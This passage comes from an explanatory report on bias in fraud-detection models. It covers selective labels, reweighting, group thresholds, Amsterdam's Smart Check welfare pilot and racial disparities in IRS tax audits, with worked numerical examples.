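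The errors that remain in the training labels are mostly legitimate cases marked as fraud, because victims report missed fraud but nothing later shows that a refusal was wrong. In benefit agencies' data, the remaining errors are mostly missed fraud, because the agencies learn only about the people they investigate.

In a hypothetical example of unequal checking, an agency pays 10,000 claimants in each of two groups, and 3% of the claims in each group are fraudulent. The agency randomly selects 500 people to check in group A and 1,500 in group B, and every check detects any fraud.

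| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Claimants | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Fraudulent claims | 300 | 300 |
| Claimants checked | 500 | 1,500 |
| Honest claimants checked | 485 | 1,455 |
| Frauds found | 15 | 45 |
| Frauds found as a share of all claimants | 0.15% | 0.45% |
| Frauds found as a share of checks | 3% | 3% |

If the agency treats unchecked claimants as honest, group B appears to cheat three times as often. If it then divides next year's 2,000 checks in proportion to recorded fraud, it will again make 500 checks in group A and 1,500 in group B, and again find 15 and 45 cases. The gap in recorded fraud will stay the same, and each year's records will seem to justify the unequal checks. If the agency checked only the group with more recorded fraud, it would find 60 cases in group B and none in group A.

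The share of checks that succeed is the same in both groups, which would alert a careful reader, but only because the agency chose people at random. Investigators normally start with the most suspicious files. If the agency did the same here, the 500 checks in group A might find 150 frauds and the 1,500 in group B 225, because the extra thousand checks would follow weaker leads. Recorded fraud would be 50% higher in group B (2.25% of claimants against 1.5%), but checks would succeed twice as often in group A (30% against 15%). An agency that counts unchecked people as honest would conclude that group B is riskier, and one that drops them from the data would conclude that group A is, although the two groups are identical.

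Pombal, Saleiro and colleagues (2022), in *Prisoners of Their Own Devices*, simulated how errors accumulate when a bank reuses its own refusals as labels. They used more than 500,000 real applications to open accounts at a large retail bank. In each of four rounds, they trained a model on three months of data, set the threshold on the next month's data, aiming to flag 5% of genuine applicants, and tested the model on the month after. Each round started a month later than the one before. After the first round, they labelled as fraud every application in the training data that earlier models had flagged, rightly or wrongly, as well as any fraud those models had missed.

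By the last round, the model was wrongly flagging 30% of genuine older applicants, up from 8%, while the simulated bank still believed that its overall false positive rate was 5%. The paper describes a threefold rise for younger applicants but gives 15% as both the starting and final rate, presumably a misprint. The true gap between the age groups still tended to widen when each group had its own threshold, set so that their false positive rates matched on the recorded labels. Discarding old training data brought the believed rate closer to the true one but increased the difference between the age groups. The simulation is harsh in assuming that no refused applicant's label is ever corrected. A bank with a working appeals desk would recover some of the lost information.

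### Reviewing a random sample

The direct remedy is to label some cases that the model did not choose. A benefit agency can check claimants drawn at random from everyone it pays. A bank can let through, at random, say one in a hundred of the payments it would otherwise block and wait to see which ones customers dispute. It then counts each of these payments as a hundred when it estimates how many of its blocks are wrong.

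*Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025) describes the choice of which cases to investigate as a trade-off between using what an organisation already knows to catch more fraud now and exploring to learn about fraud it has not yet seen. The paper cites Pinquet and colleagues (2007), who corrected for selection bias using data in which investigators had examined some randomly chosen claims.

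Random review requires many checks when fraud is rare. If the agency in the example checked 400 random claimants in each group, it would expect to find 12 frauds in each, but chance could easily put the measured rate between about 1.3% and 4.7%. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing a true rate of 3% from one of 2%, it would need roughly 3,800 checks per group. At the French card fraud rate of one in 3,000, a bank would have to review about 30,000 random payments to find ten frauds, so it would learn far more by letting through a sample of the payments it would otherwise block. The bank should bear any resulting fraud losses.

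Random checks also burden honest people. In the example, 97 of every 100 people the agency selects at random have done nothing wrong. But random selection spreads that burden evenly between the groups, unlike targeted checking.

### The Bank Account Fraud datasets

Banks rarely share records of this kind, so researchers who want to study biased fraud data often use artificial records. Jesus, Pombal and colleagues (2022), in *Turning the Tables*, built the Bank Account Fraud datasets from online applications to a large consumer bank. They added noise to the originals to protect privacy, then trained a generative adversarial network, a program that learns to produce artificial records resembling real ones. Each of the six datasets holds a million applications spread over eight months, with 30 features that include age, income and employment status. The variants differ in the biases that the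 researchers built into them:

| Dataset | Group sizes | Fraud rates | Added difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 77% and 23% | 0.9% and 1.8% | None |
| Variant I | 90% and 10% | 1.1% in both | A very small minority |
| Variant II | 50% each | 0.4% and 1.9% | A steep gap in fraud rates |
| Variant III | 50% each | 1.1% in both | Fraud is easier to recognise in one group |
| Variant IV | 50% each | 0.3% and 1.7% in training, 1.5% in both in testing | The gap in fraud rates disappears |
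| Variant V | 50% each | 1.1% in both | As in Variant III, but the advantage disappears in testing |

Jesus and colleagues trained 100 models on each dataset without trying to make them fair, and set each threshold to flag 5% of genuine applicants. On the base dataset, the models that caught the most fraud wrongly flagged applicants over 50 more than three times as often as younger ones. Jesus and colleagues suggest that thieves prefer to impersonate older people because banks offer them larger credit lines. If so, honest older applicants face more suspicion because criminals impersonate people their age.

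The datasets have the selective labels problem, since the original bank knew the outcome only for applicants it had accepted. The distortion should be small because the bank had rejected applicants only through legal checks and basic eligibility rules. Jesus and colleagues also warn against using models trained on these data in a real bank, because fraud changes too quickly and varies too much from place to place.

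### Removing the protected attribute

The simplest correction is to remove the characteristic that should not count, such as age or nationality, from the model's inputs. The developer must then do the harder work of finding proxies, which are other features that reveal the same characteristic. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues describe two methods. The developer can drop every feature whose correlation with the characteristic exceeds a set limit, or train a second model to predict the characteristic from the remaining features, remove the feature that contributes most to the prediction, and repeat until no remaining feature contributes much. Rotterdam's model used proxies, including neighbourhood and enrolment in a language course.

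Pombal, Cruz and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Unfairness in Fraud Detection through Model and Data Bias Interactions*, tested when this correction helps. They again used more than 500,000 real account applications, about 1% of them fraudulent, and added artificial columns, including one that assigned each application to an invented group, A or B, so they controlled exactly how the group was related to fraud. For each kind of bias they generated ten versions of the data and trained six types of model, with 50 settings of each, both with and without access to the group. They compared the errors of the best performers at an overall false positive rate of 5%, and treated a ratio of error rates between 0.8 and 1.25 as fair.

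| Bias added to the data | What happened to the errors |
|---|---|
| Group A made up 90% or 99% of applicants, with no other difference | Equal on average, but with large swings between versions |
| Fraud was two or four times as common in group A | Group A had more false alerts and less missed fraud |
| Fraud was equally common, but harder to recognise in group A | Group A had more false alerts and more missed fraud |
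| False fraud labels doubled group A's recorded fraud rate | Group A had more false alerts, with a wider gap than when its fraud rate was really double |
| Fraud was twice as common in group A, but label changes hid the difference | Roughly equal errors |

When the groups differed only in how common fraud was, leaving group membership out of the model's inputs balanced the error rates, and so did equalising the fraud rates in the training data. Neither method helped when fraud was harder to recognise in group A. The fraud rates were already equal in that case, and leaving out group membership widened the gap in false alerts. A likely reason is that two of the added columns distinguished fraud from honest applications in group B but not in group A. Without group membership as an input, a model has to use those columns in the same way for everyone.

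The successful case is also easier than any a bank will meet. Genuine applicants in groups A and B looked alike in every column except the group, so a model trained without that column had to treat them alike. In real data, age and nationality are correlated with income, address history and documents. The experiment is better evidence that the right correction depends on the cause of the gap, which a bank usually has to guess. Random forests, which combine many decision trees, were the fairest type of model under the other biases, but the most unfair and erratic when fraud was harder to recognise in one group.

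The differences between versions matter for auditors because, with 99% of applicants in one group, a model could be unfair to either group even though the researchers had assigned the groups at random.

### Reweighting the training data

Reweighting keeps all the records but makes some of them count for more. The developer sorts the training cases by group and label and counts each of the four combinations. The next step is to work out how many cases each combination would contain if fraud were equally common in both groups. The weight of a case is the expected number divided by the actual one:

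weight = (cases in the group × cases with the label) / (all cases × cases in the group with that label)

Yalcin, Ozturk and colleagues (2025), in *Fair for a few*, give the counts for 900,000 training records from the base dataset, which are enough to work out the weights:

| | Actual cases | Expected cases | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older, fraud | 1,332 | 423 | 0.32 |
| Older, genuine | 37,062 | 37,971 | 1.02 |
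| Younger, fraud | 8,594 | 9,503 | 1.11 |
| Younger, genuine | 853,012 | 852,103 | 1.00 |

Before weighting, 3.5% of older applicants' records and 1.0% of younger applicants' records are fraudulent. After weighting, the share is 1.1% in both groups. During training, a mistake on an older applicant's fraudulent record counts about a third as much as a mistake on an ordinary record, so the model is less likely to treat age, or anything correlated with it, as a sign of fraud.

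Reweighting is sensible if the gap only reflects who was checked. If thieves really do use older people's identities more often, the weights make the model underestimate a real risk, and thieves will open more accounts in older people's names. The calculation is the same in both cases, and the counts alone cannot show which one applies.

Age gaps reported in different studies are not necessarily comparable, because the studies may group applicants differently. Yalcin and colleagues and the dataset's creators both divide applicants at about 50, but older applicants make up 4% of Yalcin and colleagues' records and 23% of those in the original paper. The dataset stores age in bands, so the two studies may have put one band in different groups.

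A small group with few fraud cases also makes a model harder to train and correct. Yalcin and colleagues trained four standard models on the unaltered records. Three were about 99% accurate but caught almost no fraud, and one of these flagged nobody. The fourth caught 34% of the fraud, but only 5% of its alerts were right. The researchers then drew a training sample with equal numbers from each combination of age group and fraud status, and applied a method called learning fair representations, which re-encodes the records so that they reveal less about the group. The older group's flag rate fell to 1.18 times the younger group's, within the range the researchers count as acceptable, but only 2% of the alerts were right. The published accuracy of 72% implies that the model flagged more than a quarter of all applicants. Ordinary models trained on the same sample had reported precision and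 accuracy both near 76%. These figures probably come from a test set with equal amounts of fraud and genuine cases, because they cannot both be true at a fraud rate of 1.1%.

Other researchers try to correct the labels. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues train a committee of models on the doubtful labels and review the cases where it disagrees with the recorded label, starting with the strongest disagreements. They change a label only if doing so brings the groups' fraud rates closer together. Models trained on the corrected labels had on average 150% better demographic parity than models trained on the uncorrected ones, though some competing methods caught more fraud. *GFLC* also checks whether similar cases carry the same label, and helps most when many labels are wrong. In both papers the researchers had corrupted the labels on purpose, so they knew the correct ones, which a bank does not.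 *GFLC* was also tested on Variant II, where fraud is almost five times as common in one group as in the other, so labels that fully met its parity goal would have to be wrong.

*Efficient and Interpretable Transformer for Counterfactual Fairness* (2026) found that fairness varied substantially between models trained on the base dataset. Its own method achieved counterfactual fairness, which requires that an applicant's result would have been the same had they belonged to another group, with little loss of performance. The method does not guarantee equal error rates between groups.

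### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried reweighting on a model that it then used on real welfare applicants. Caseworkers there read each application and pass suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank records, summon applicants and visit homes unannounced. *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw, republished by the Pulitzer Center, reports that more than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. In 2019 the city began to design Smart Check, a model that would take over the caseworkers' first screening, so that it could investigate fewer people and find more errors among them. The city expected to save €2.4 million a year and to keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

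The model was an explainable boosting machine, whose predictions people can trace back to individual inputs. It used 15 inputs, including earlier benefits, total assets and the number of addresses on file. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, and avoided likely proxies such as postcodes. Applications that scored above 0.56 went for further checks. According to *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the Dutch government's public Algorithm Register, one employee decided whether a flagged case deserved investigation, another investigated it, and a third decided on the benefit.

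The training data came from 3,400 past investigations, so the model learned only from people already under suspicion. More than half of those cases had the label "investigation-worthy", whereas caseworkers flagged about 7% of the wider population, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. The city admitted that the label was open to interpretation.

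In March 2022, the Participation Council, an advisory body of benefit recipients and advocates, asked the city to stop. It argued that only around 3% of applications were fraudulent and that processing so much personal data to find them was disproportionate. According to openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform, the city carried on but removed variables that the council considered discriminatory, such as year of birth.

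For its first full test, the city ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-examined the flagged cases, with no consequences for the applicants. The results for the original model differed sharply by nationality:

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of applicants with nothing to investigate | 25.86% | 43.88% |
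| Wrong flags, as a share of all flags | 39.60% | 33.33% |

Dutch applicants did worse on the last measure, because flags against them were more often mistaken. The city chose to equalise the share of all applicants in each group whom the model wrongly flagged, so that needless investigations would burden each group equally. By that measure, the model wrongly flagged applicants with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as Western ones, and men 14% more often than women. The caseworkers' errors instead fell more heavily on women and Dutch nationals. The percentages also imply that about 60% of the non-Dutch and 47% of the Dutch applications in the test data were worth investigating, a mix very different from the ordinary stream of applicants.

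The city then reweighted the training data. It gave Western applicants more weight and non-Western applicants less among cases labelled investigation-worthy, and did the reverse among the other cases. The gap in wrongly flagged applicants between Western and non-Western nationalities nearly disappeared. But the gap in how often a flag was mistaken grew substantially, and so did the existing gap between parents and other applicants, which the city had not examined. Internal tests suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. The city told the public in the Algorithm Register that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics.

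### The live pilot

In 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 new applications through the model. Lighthouse Reports dates this pilot from June to August, while the city dates it from April to August. The bias reappeared in the opposite direction. The model was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than others. It also flagged more people than the caseworkers had and was barely better at finding applications that deserved investigation.

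The city's account on openresearch.amsterdam is more favorable. It reports that the model appeared to perform better than the old method and raised fewer false alarms, while the analysis of bias was inconclusive. The sources differ on whether caseworkers screened the same applications alongside the model, which would have been the most direct comparison.

Lighthouse Reports thinks that the threshold was too low, which is unsurprising because most people in the training set deserved investigation. A higher threshold would have cut the number of flags, but the low one does not obviously explain why the bias changed direction. The shares were equal in testing for one model, at one threshold, on one set of past applicants. The live applicants were different people in different proportions, and reweighting had adjusted the model to the old ones. Hilde Weerts, who studies algorithmic fairness,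 told Cursor in 2026, for *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination*, that one can really establish discrimination only after it has happened. On that view, a test on past data can give a reason to try a model, but the city still has to measure what happens once it is live.

Chance could also explain the gap. Suppose that half of the 1,600 applicants were women and that the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men. That would be 80 men, and a rate 22% higher for women would be 98 women. With no real bias, a gap of 18 people or more would occur about one time in six. If the model had wrongly flagged 20% of the men, the same relative gap would occur by chance only about one time in thirty. How strongly a 22% gap suggests bias therefore depends on how many people were wrongly flagged. At the 10% rate, the city would have needed roughly 6,400 applications, four times as many, for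 an 80% chance of detecting a gap of this size.

Bias is harder to detect in smaller groups. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that a model balanced by nationality might still discriminate against migrant women, or against migrant women in certain neighbourhoods. If the rate of wrong flags among 100 such applicants were 12.2% instead of 10%, a relative increase of 22%, about two more people would be wrongly flagged. The pilot also could not reliably measure how many faulty applications the model had missed, because investigators seldom looked closely at the people it had not flagged.

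Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible for welfare, stopped the project in November 2023 because the city could not be certain of preventing unintended discrimination. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, had wanted about another year of testing. The city council agreed to end the work in April 2024. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 on a contract with the consultancy Deloitte. Caseworkers took over the screening again. The city's own analysis had found that their decisions were biased against women and Dutch nationals.

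## How thresholds and selection rules distribute errors

Amsterdam sent every application that scored above 0.56 for further checks, and the journalists who examined the project thought this threshold was too low. Whether they were right depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does and who is harmed.

### A threshold based on costs

Suppose a bank estimates that a payment has a probability p of being fraudulent. Blocking a genuine payment costs C, letting a fraudulent one through costs L, and correct decisions cost nothing. The expected cost of blocking is then (1 − p) × C and the expected cost of letting the payment through is p × L, so the bank does best to block when

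p × L > (1 − p) × C, that is, when p > C / (C + L)

With C = €10 (staff time and a lost fee) and L = €190, the threshold is 10/200, or 5%. A payment exactly at the threshold is 19 times as likely to be genuine as fraudulent. Blocking it still makes sense for the bank, because a missed fraud costs 19 times as much as a needless block.

The €10 doesn't include the customer's losses. If a needless block also costs the customer €90 on average, in late fees, missed trains and time on the phone, then C is €100 and the threshold rises to 100/290, or about 34%. Suppose 1,000 payments each have a 10% chance of being fraudulent. Blocking all of them saves the bank €19,000 in fraud and costs it €9,000, so a bank that counts only its own costs will block them. The 900 honest customers lose another €81,000. Blocking a payment with a fraud probability between 5% and 34% saves the bank money only because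 the customer bears most of the cost of a mistake.

An average of €90 also hides large differences between customers. A customer with a second card in the same wallet might lose €10, which would justify a threshold of about 10%. Someone whose only card fails at a petrol station at night might lose €300, which would justify a threshold of 62%. If a larger share of one group has only one card, a single threshold will cost that group more even when its false positive rate is no higher.

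L depends on who has to pay for fraud. European regulators put users' share of losses at 38% for card fraud and around 85% for credit transfers, so a bank that weighs only its own losses will set very different thresholds for the same €190 theft:

| Who bears the €190 | Bank's loss | Bank's threshold | A payment with a 10% chance of fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bank refunds everything | €190 | 5% | Blocked |
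| The customer bears 38% | €118 | 8% | Blocked |
| The customer bears 85% | €28.50 | 26% | Goes through |

A law that makes banks refund victims therefore protects people who would have lost money to thieves, but it also leads banks to block more honest customers. The bank in the last row comes closest to the 34% that results from counting everyone's costs, but only because it ignores both the harm to customers it blocks by mistake and the losses of customers robbed by thieves.

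The threshold also depends on the size of the payment. If C stays at €10, the threshold is 20% for a fraud that would cost the bank €40 and 0.5% for one that would cost it €1,990. Customers who make small payments will have fewer payments blocked and get less protection, although €40 may matter more to them than €1,990 does to someone richer.

Sellers' costs can also be very different from a bank's. *Multiple Attribute Fairness* (M Y, Ravindran and colleagues, 2022), a study of online transactions by researchers at the software company Adobe, states that declining a genuine customer costs much more than allowing a fraudster. C is then larger than L, so the threshold is above 50%.

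### When capacity sets the threshold

The cost rule assumes that the organisation can act on every case above the threshold. An agency that can investigate only k cases usually ranks them all by score and checks the top k. The threshold is then the score of the kth case, and it changes when staff leave or claims pile up.

Suppose an agency pays two groups of 10,000 claimants, and each group has 180 fraudulent claims. In group A, 200 claims have a 60% chance of being fraudulent and 200 have a 30% chance. In group B, 50 claims have a 60% chance and 500 have a 30% chance. All the other claims are honest and score near zero. If the agency can't check all the claims at 30%, it picks among them at random.

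| | 250 checks | 600 checks | 950 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A claimants checked | 200 | 300 | 400 |
| Group B claimants checked | 50 | 300 | 550 |
| Honest claimants checked in A | 80 | 150 | 220 |
| Honest claimants checked in B | 20 | 195 | 370 |
| Frauds found in A | 120 | 150 | 180 |
| Frauds found in B | 30 | 105 | 180 |

With 250 checks, an honest claimant in group A is four times as likely to be investigated as one in group B. With 950 checks, an honest claimant in group B is 1.7 times as likely to be investigated as one in group A. An auditor would therefore conclude that the agency treated group A unfairly in a year with few staff, and group B unfairly after it hired more, although the model and the claimants had not changed.

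If the claims were card payments and the frauds were thefts from the cardholders, the first 250 checks would catch two thirds of the fraud against group A and a sixth of the fraud against group B. Extra staff would help B's victims far more than A's. Staffing can also override a judgement about how to weigh unnecessary checks against missed fraud. A threshold of 5% would lead to all 950 checks and a threshold of 34% to only 250, but an agency with staff for 600 will probably make 600 either way.

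### An audit of card fraud models

How an auditor sets the threshold can also determine whether a gap appears at all, as it did when Kamalaruban and colleagues compared men and women. They used two synthetic datasets. Sparkov simulates 1,000 cardholders over 2019 and 2020, and the other, made by IBM, simulates 2,000 Americans over several decades. For each dataset, they trained LightGBM models, which combine many small decision trees, on features describing each card's recent use. They trained every model ten times with different random seeds, averaged the results, and repeated the exercise without gender as an input.

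Under a common threshold, men and women had similar detection rates, and the gaps in false positive rate and precision became significant only after the researchers divided each gap by the larger of the two rates. The area under the ROC curve, the usual overall measure of a classifier, was above 0.9 for both sexes, with almost no gap between them. It mostly reflects a model's performance on genuine payments, which far outnumber fraudulent ones.

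Separate thresholds for women and men, each set to give five false alerts per true one, produced a detection gap only on the IBM data. Suppose a common threshold gives women six false alerts per true one and men four. To bring both to five, a bank would raise the threshold for women, letting through more of the fraud on their cards, and lower it for men. Results under a common threshold show what customers would experience at a bank that treats every score alike, while results under separate thresholds show whether the model would protect both sexes equally well at the same ratio of false to true alerts. A bank should know both, but only the first describes its customers' present situation.

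At stricter settings, which allow fewer false alerts per true one, significant gaps appeared on both datasets in the share of frauds detected and the share of stolen money detected. The gaps could shrink again at the strictest settings, because the model caught little fraud against anyone. Banks often prefer strict settings to avoid annoying customers, so an audit done only at five false alerts per true one could miss the gaps their customers face.

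Removing gender from the inputs did not narrow the gaps. Kamalaruban and colleagues attribute this to proxies for gender among the remaining features, though they did not identify which ones.

These results are less steady than the ten runs make them look. Each run changed only the random seed used in training, so the averages don't reflect variation in which simulated people were in the test set, and the Sparkov test set had only 924 of them. The measures are also absolute differences, so they show the size of a gap but not which sex was worse off. Five of the seven researchers worked for Featurespace, the fraud detection company that paid for the study, although the findings do little to promote its products.

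Their training method also matters for anyone who wants to use the cost rule. To make fraud less rare, they cut the Sparkov training set from 879,000 payments to 109,000, of which 4.78% were fraudulent. If they dropped only genuine payments, about 0.6% of the original set was fraudulent, and the model's scores will overstate the risk. A score of 5% would correspond to a real probability of about 0.6%. If a bank blocked every payment scoring above 5%, then among those just over the threshold it would stop about 160 genuine payments for each fraud, when its costs justified only 19. The bank has to convert the scores back into probabilities before it applies the rule.

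M Y and colleagues left all protected attributes out of their model of real online transactions, but its rates of false alerts and missed fraud still varied widely between countries. Their results confirm that leaving a characteristic out of a fraud model does not always equalise its errors. They studied country and currency, not sex, so the gender gaps in the synthetic data remain unconfirmed by this work.

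### Separate thresholds for each group

One response is to keep the model unchanged and give each group its own threshold. The method is closely associated with Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), who proposed equalised odds and equality of opportunity. It requires only each person's score, group and label, so a bank can apply it to a model it bought from someone else.

The insurer from the earlier comparison of error rates illustrates the method. In group A, 100 of the 1,000 claims each have an 82% chance of being fraudulent, and the other 900 each have a 2% chance. In group B, the corresponding chances are 55% and 5%.

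| | Detection rate, A | Detection rate, B | False positive rate, A | False positive rate, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold at 50% | 82% | 55% | 2% | 5% |
| Equal detection, by investigating more of B | 82% | 82% | 2% | 62% |
| Equal detection, by investigating less of A | 55% | 55% | 1.3% | 5% |
| Equal detection and equal false positives | 55% | 55% | 5% | 5% |

To raise detection in group B to 82%, the insurer has to investigate a random 60% of B's low-risk claims, which puts 513 more honest people under suspicion. The insurer could instead lower detection in group A by ignoring a random third of A's high-risk claims, the ones most likely to be fraudulent. Full equalised odds requires it to ignore a third of A's high-risk claims and also investigate 34 of A's low-risk ones, solely to raise A's false positive rate to B's, which benefits nobody in group B. A finer score would require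 less randomness, but the insurer could still equalise the groups only by investigating more people in B or by doing a worse job in A.

M Y and colleagues note that exact equality generally needs random decisions of this kind, which they consider impractical. They instead require only that each country's rates lie within two standard deviations of the average across countries. They try a grid of thresholds for each country, discard those that leave its error rates too far from the average, and pick the best performer among the rest. This considerably reduced the differences between countries in their data. The standard is weak, though, because a wide spread of rates also makes the standard deviation large. With five groups or fewer, no group can be more than two standard deviations from the mean, so a bank that wrongly blocked 1% of men and 50% of women would pass. M Y and colleagues say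 that the measure is meant for characteristics with many values.

A common objection to separate thresholds is that they treat people with the same risk differently. In the third row of the table, the insurer doesn't investigate some claimants in group A who have an 82% chance of fraud, but it investigates everyone in group B who has a 55% chance. If C and L are the same for everybody, the cost rule gives one threshold, and any other arrangement costs more in total.

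The objection loses its force when the same score means a different risk in each group, because treating equal risks equally then requires different cut-offs on the score. It also loses force when a mistake harms one group more. At the invented bank, a wrongly flagged payment had a 2.5% chance of causing lasting harm in group A and a 20% chance in group B. If lasting harm costs a customer €400, the expected cost of a false alert is €10 in A and €80 in B. Adding the bank's own cost of €10 per false alert gives thresholds of about 10% and 32%. But B's customers would then lose more to thieves. The difference in harm comes from who can use the bank's app, so setting the threshold by whether a customer can verify a payment would be more accurate than setting it by group.

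The other objection is legal. M Y and colleagues describe two American doctrines. Disparate treatment covers explicit discrimination on a protected characteristic, and disparate impact covers practices that look neutral but burden groups unevenly. Leaving sex out of a model addresses disparate treatment but may not reduce disparate impact. A separate threshold for women reduces an uneven burden, but it explicitly treats women differently, which may itself be unlawful. M Y and colleagues leave protected attributes out of their model to avoid disparate treatment, but then choose thresholds by country, so their decisions still use the attribute. A court might treat this the same as using it in the model.

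### Who the American tax authority audits

An organisation also cannot set separate thresholds for different groups if it does not know which group a person belongs to. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the American tax authority, does not record taxpayers' race, so its selection of returns for audit is formally race-blind. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024) examined about 148 million returns for the tax year 2014 and the roughly 780,000 audits of them. An underpayment found in an audit can be an honest mistake, so the study covers more than fraud.

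They estimated the probability that each taxpayer was Black from first name, surname and neighbourhood:

P(Black | names, neighbourhood) ∝ P(Black) × P(first name | Black) × P(surname | Black) × P(neighbourhood | Black)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". To get a probability, the same product is calculated for non-Black taxpayers, and the first product is divided by the sum of the two. Suppose 12% of people are Black, and a taxpayer's first name is three times as common among Black people as among others, their surname is twice as common, and living in their neighbourhood is four times as common. Together, these multiply the odds that the taxpayer is Black by 24, which raises the probability from 12% to 77%. The formula treats names and neighbourhood as unrelated among people of the same race, which is not quite true.

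The researchers then calculated the audit gap in two ways. One weights each return by the probability that the taxpayer is Black, which tends to understate the gap. The other measures how steeply audit rates rise with that probability, which tends to overstate the gap because, even among Black taxpayers, those whose names and addresses are most strongly associated with Black Americans are audited more often. The true figure should lie between the two. To check this, they matched about 2.5 million taxpayers to North Carolina voter records, which list self-reported race.

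Black taxpayers were 2.9 to 4.7 times as likely to be audited as other taxpayers, a difference of 0.81 to 1.34 percentage points when the overall audit rate was 0.54%. Most of the gap arose among people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit, a payment to workers on low and moderate incomes. Black claimants were audited at 2.9 to 4.4 times the rate of other claimants, and the gap was widest among unmarried men with dependants. The IRS conducts about two thirds of its audits of claimants before it pays the refund, so they have to wait for the money.

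To find out why without running into the selective labels problem, the researchers turned to almost 72,000 returns that the IRS had audited at random between 2010 and 2014. Elzayn and colleagues simulated several ways of selecting 1.45% of the credit's claimants, the actual audit rate, and compared the results by race, using the more cautious of their two estimates:

| Claimants selected | Black claimants audited | Other claimants audited |
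|---|---|---|
| Actual IRS selection | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Largest predicted overclaims of credits | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| Largest true overclaims of credits | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| Largest predicted total underpayment | 0.45% | 1.71% |
| Largest true total underpayment | 0.74% | 1.63% |

Changing the target from overclaimed credits to total underpayment reversed the gap. Overclaimed credits often involve a child who does not meet the rules. This error is more common on Black taxpayers' returns, probably in part because the rules fit unmarried parents badly. The largest total underpayments come mostly from people who hide so much business income that they appear to qualify for the credit, and these people are disproportionately not Black. The result held at every audit rate the researchers tried, from 0.1% to 3%, so changing capacity would not have reversed the direction of the gap, as it did in the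 invented agency.

It made a less clear difference whether the IRS looked for any underpayment or for the largest sums. When the researchers trained models to predict whether an audit would find at least $100, the models selected more Black claimants if the target was total underpayment and fewer if it was overclaimed credits.

Prediction errors widened the racial gap, which was about 60% larger when returns were selected by predicted overclaims than by true ones. The IRS uses birth records to check who a child's parents are, but the father was missing from these records for 53.6% of children on Black claimants' returns and 36.9% of those on other claimants' returns. After Elzayn and colleagues removed six features that differed markedly by race, their own model found a similar amount of underpayment with a much smaller gap.

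Auditing by predicted total underpayment, the better target, would find about $10,200 per return, compared with $5,100 in overclaimed credits under the credit-based rule. It would also raise examination costs nearly tenfold. An audit of a claimant with substantial business income cost the IRS about $370 on average, while other audits of claimants cost about $23. The extra money found would far exceed the extra cost, but an agency with a fixed budget would find more per dollar of staff time with the cheaper audits. It therefore has a financial reason to keep the target that produces the racial gap.

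### What the IRS changed

The IRS commissioner acknowledged the disparity in May 2023. In September the IRS (2023) told Congress that it had adjusted how its risk scores use information about where children live, and that it was piloting two other ways of selecting claimants. It introduced a new scoring model in 2024, according to *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025), a report by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA). One pilot was due to start in fiscal 2025 and tests a machine-learning model against the existing selection program. The other began in August 2024 and selects claimants' business expenses for audit by mail, a cheaper way to pursue the larger underpayments.

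The IRS also cut new audits of the credit's claimants by 53%, from 183,607 in fiscal 2023 to 86,521 in fiscal 2024. Fewer Black claimants will have faced an audit, but reducing the number of audits does not by itself make selection more even. If the IRS had reduced both groups' 2014 audit rates by 53%, the rates would have been 1.4% and 0.5%, and Black claimants would still have been audited 2.9 times as often.

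TIGTA found that the IRS had set no measurable goal for reducing the disparity. Officials planned to estimate the race of audited taxpayers once most audits had closed. They also said that people with similar levels of noncompliance should face similar audit risk, but that principle does not determine whether a $5,000 overclaimed credit and $5,000 of unpaid tax on hidden business income count as similar. The simulations suggest that the racial gap depends heavily on this choice. An advisory subcommittee called the changes promising in a letter published by the Treasury Department (2024), but could not tell from the available data whether they would work.

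*Tax Enforcement* (2024), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal agencies for Congress, found another flaw in how the IRS measures success. The IRS aims for a low share of audits that change nothing, but it counts audits of people who never answer its letters as successes. Its own research found that Black taxpayers are less likely to reply. Because the IRS uses past results to plan future audits, it may keep selecting people who do not answer letters, believing it has found people who cheat. GAO also found that some risk scores varied by sex and had not been updated since 2001. The IRS agreed to all six of GAO's recommendations, including one to calculate the measure without audits in which the taxpayer never replied.

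The IRS's capacity has since fallen further. The Journal of Accountancy reported that staff cuts contributed to a 30% drop in new audits of individuals between fiscal 2024 and 2025. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the IRS research unit that estimates taxpayers' race lost 63 employees who had worked on AI. That leaves fewer people to find out whether the new selection rules have narrowed the gap.

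## What analyst review changes

A selection rule determines which cases an analyst reviews, and the analyst can still clear honest people who were flagged by mistake. Organisations often present this review as their main safeguard. How much harm it prevents, and for which groups, depends on what analysts can see, how they use the score and how much time they have.

### What an analyst sees and decides

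*On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) describes how a large online retailer reviews purchases for fraud. Its model scores each purchase from 0 to 1,000. The retailer automatically approves any purchase that scores below 500, about 82% of the total, and declines any above 617, about 3%. Analysts review the purchases in between, along with some that the retailer's own rules pick out.

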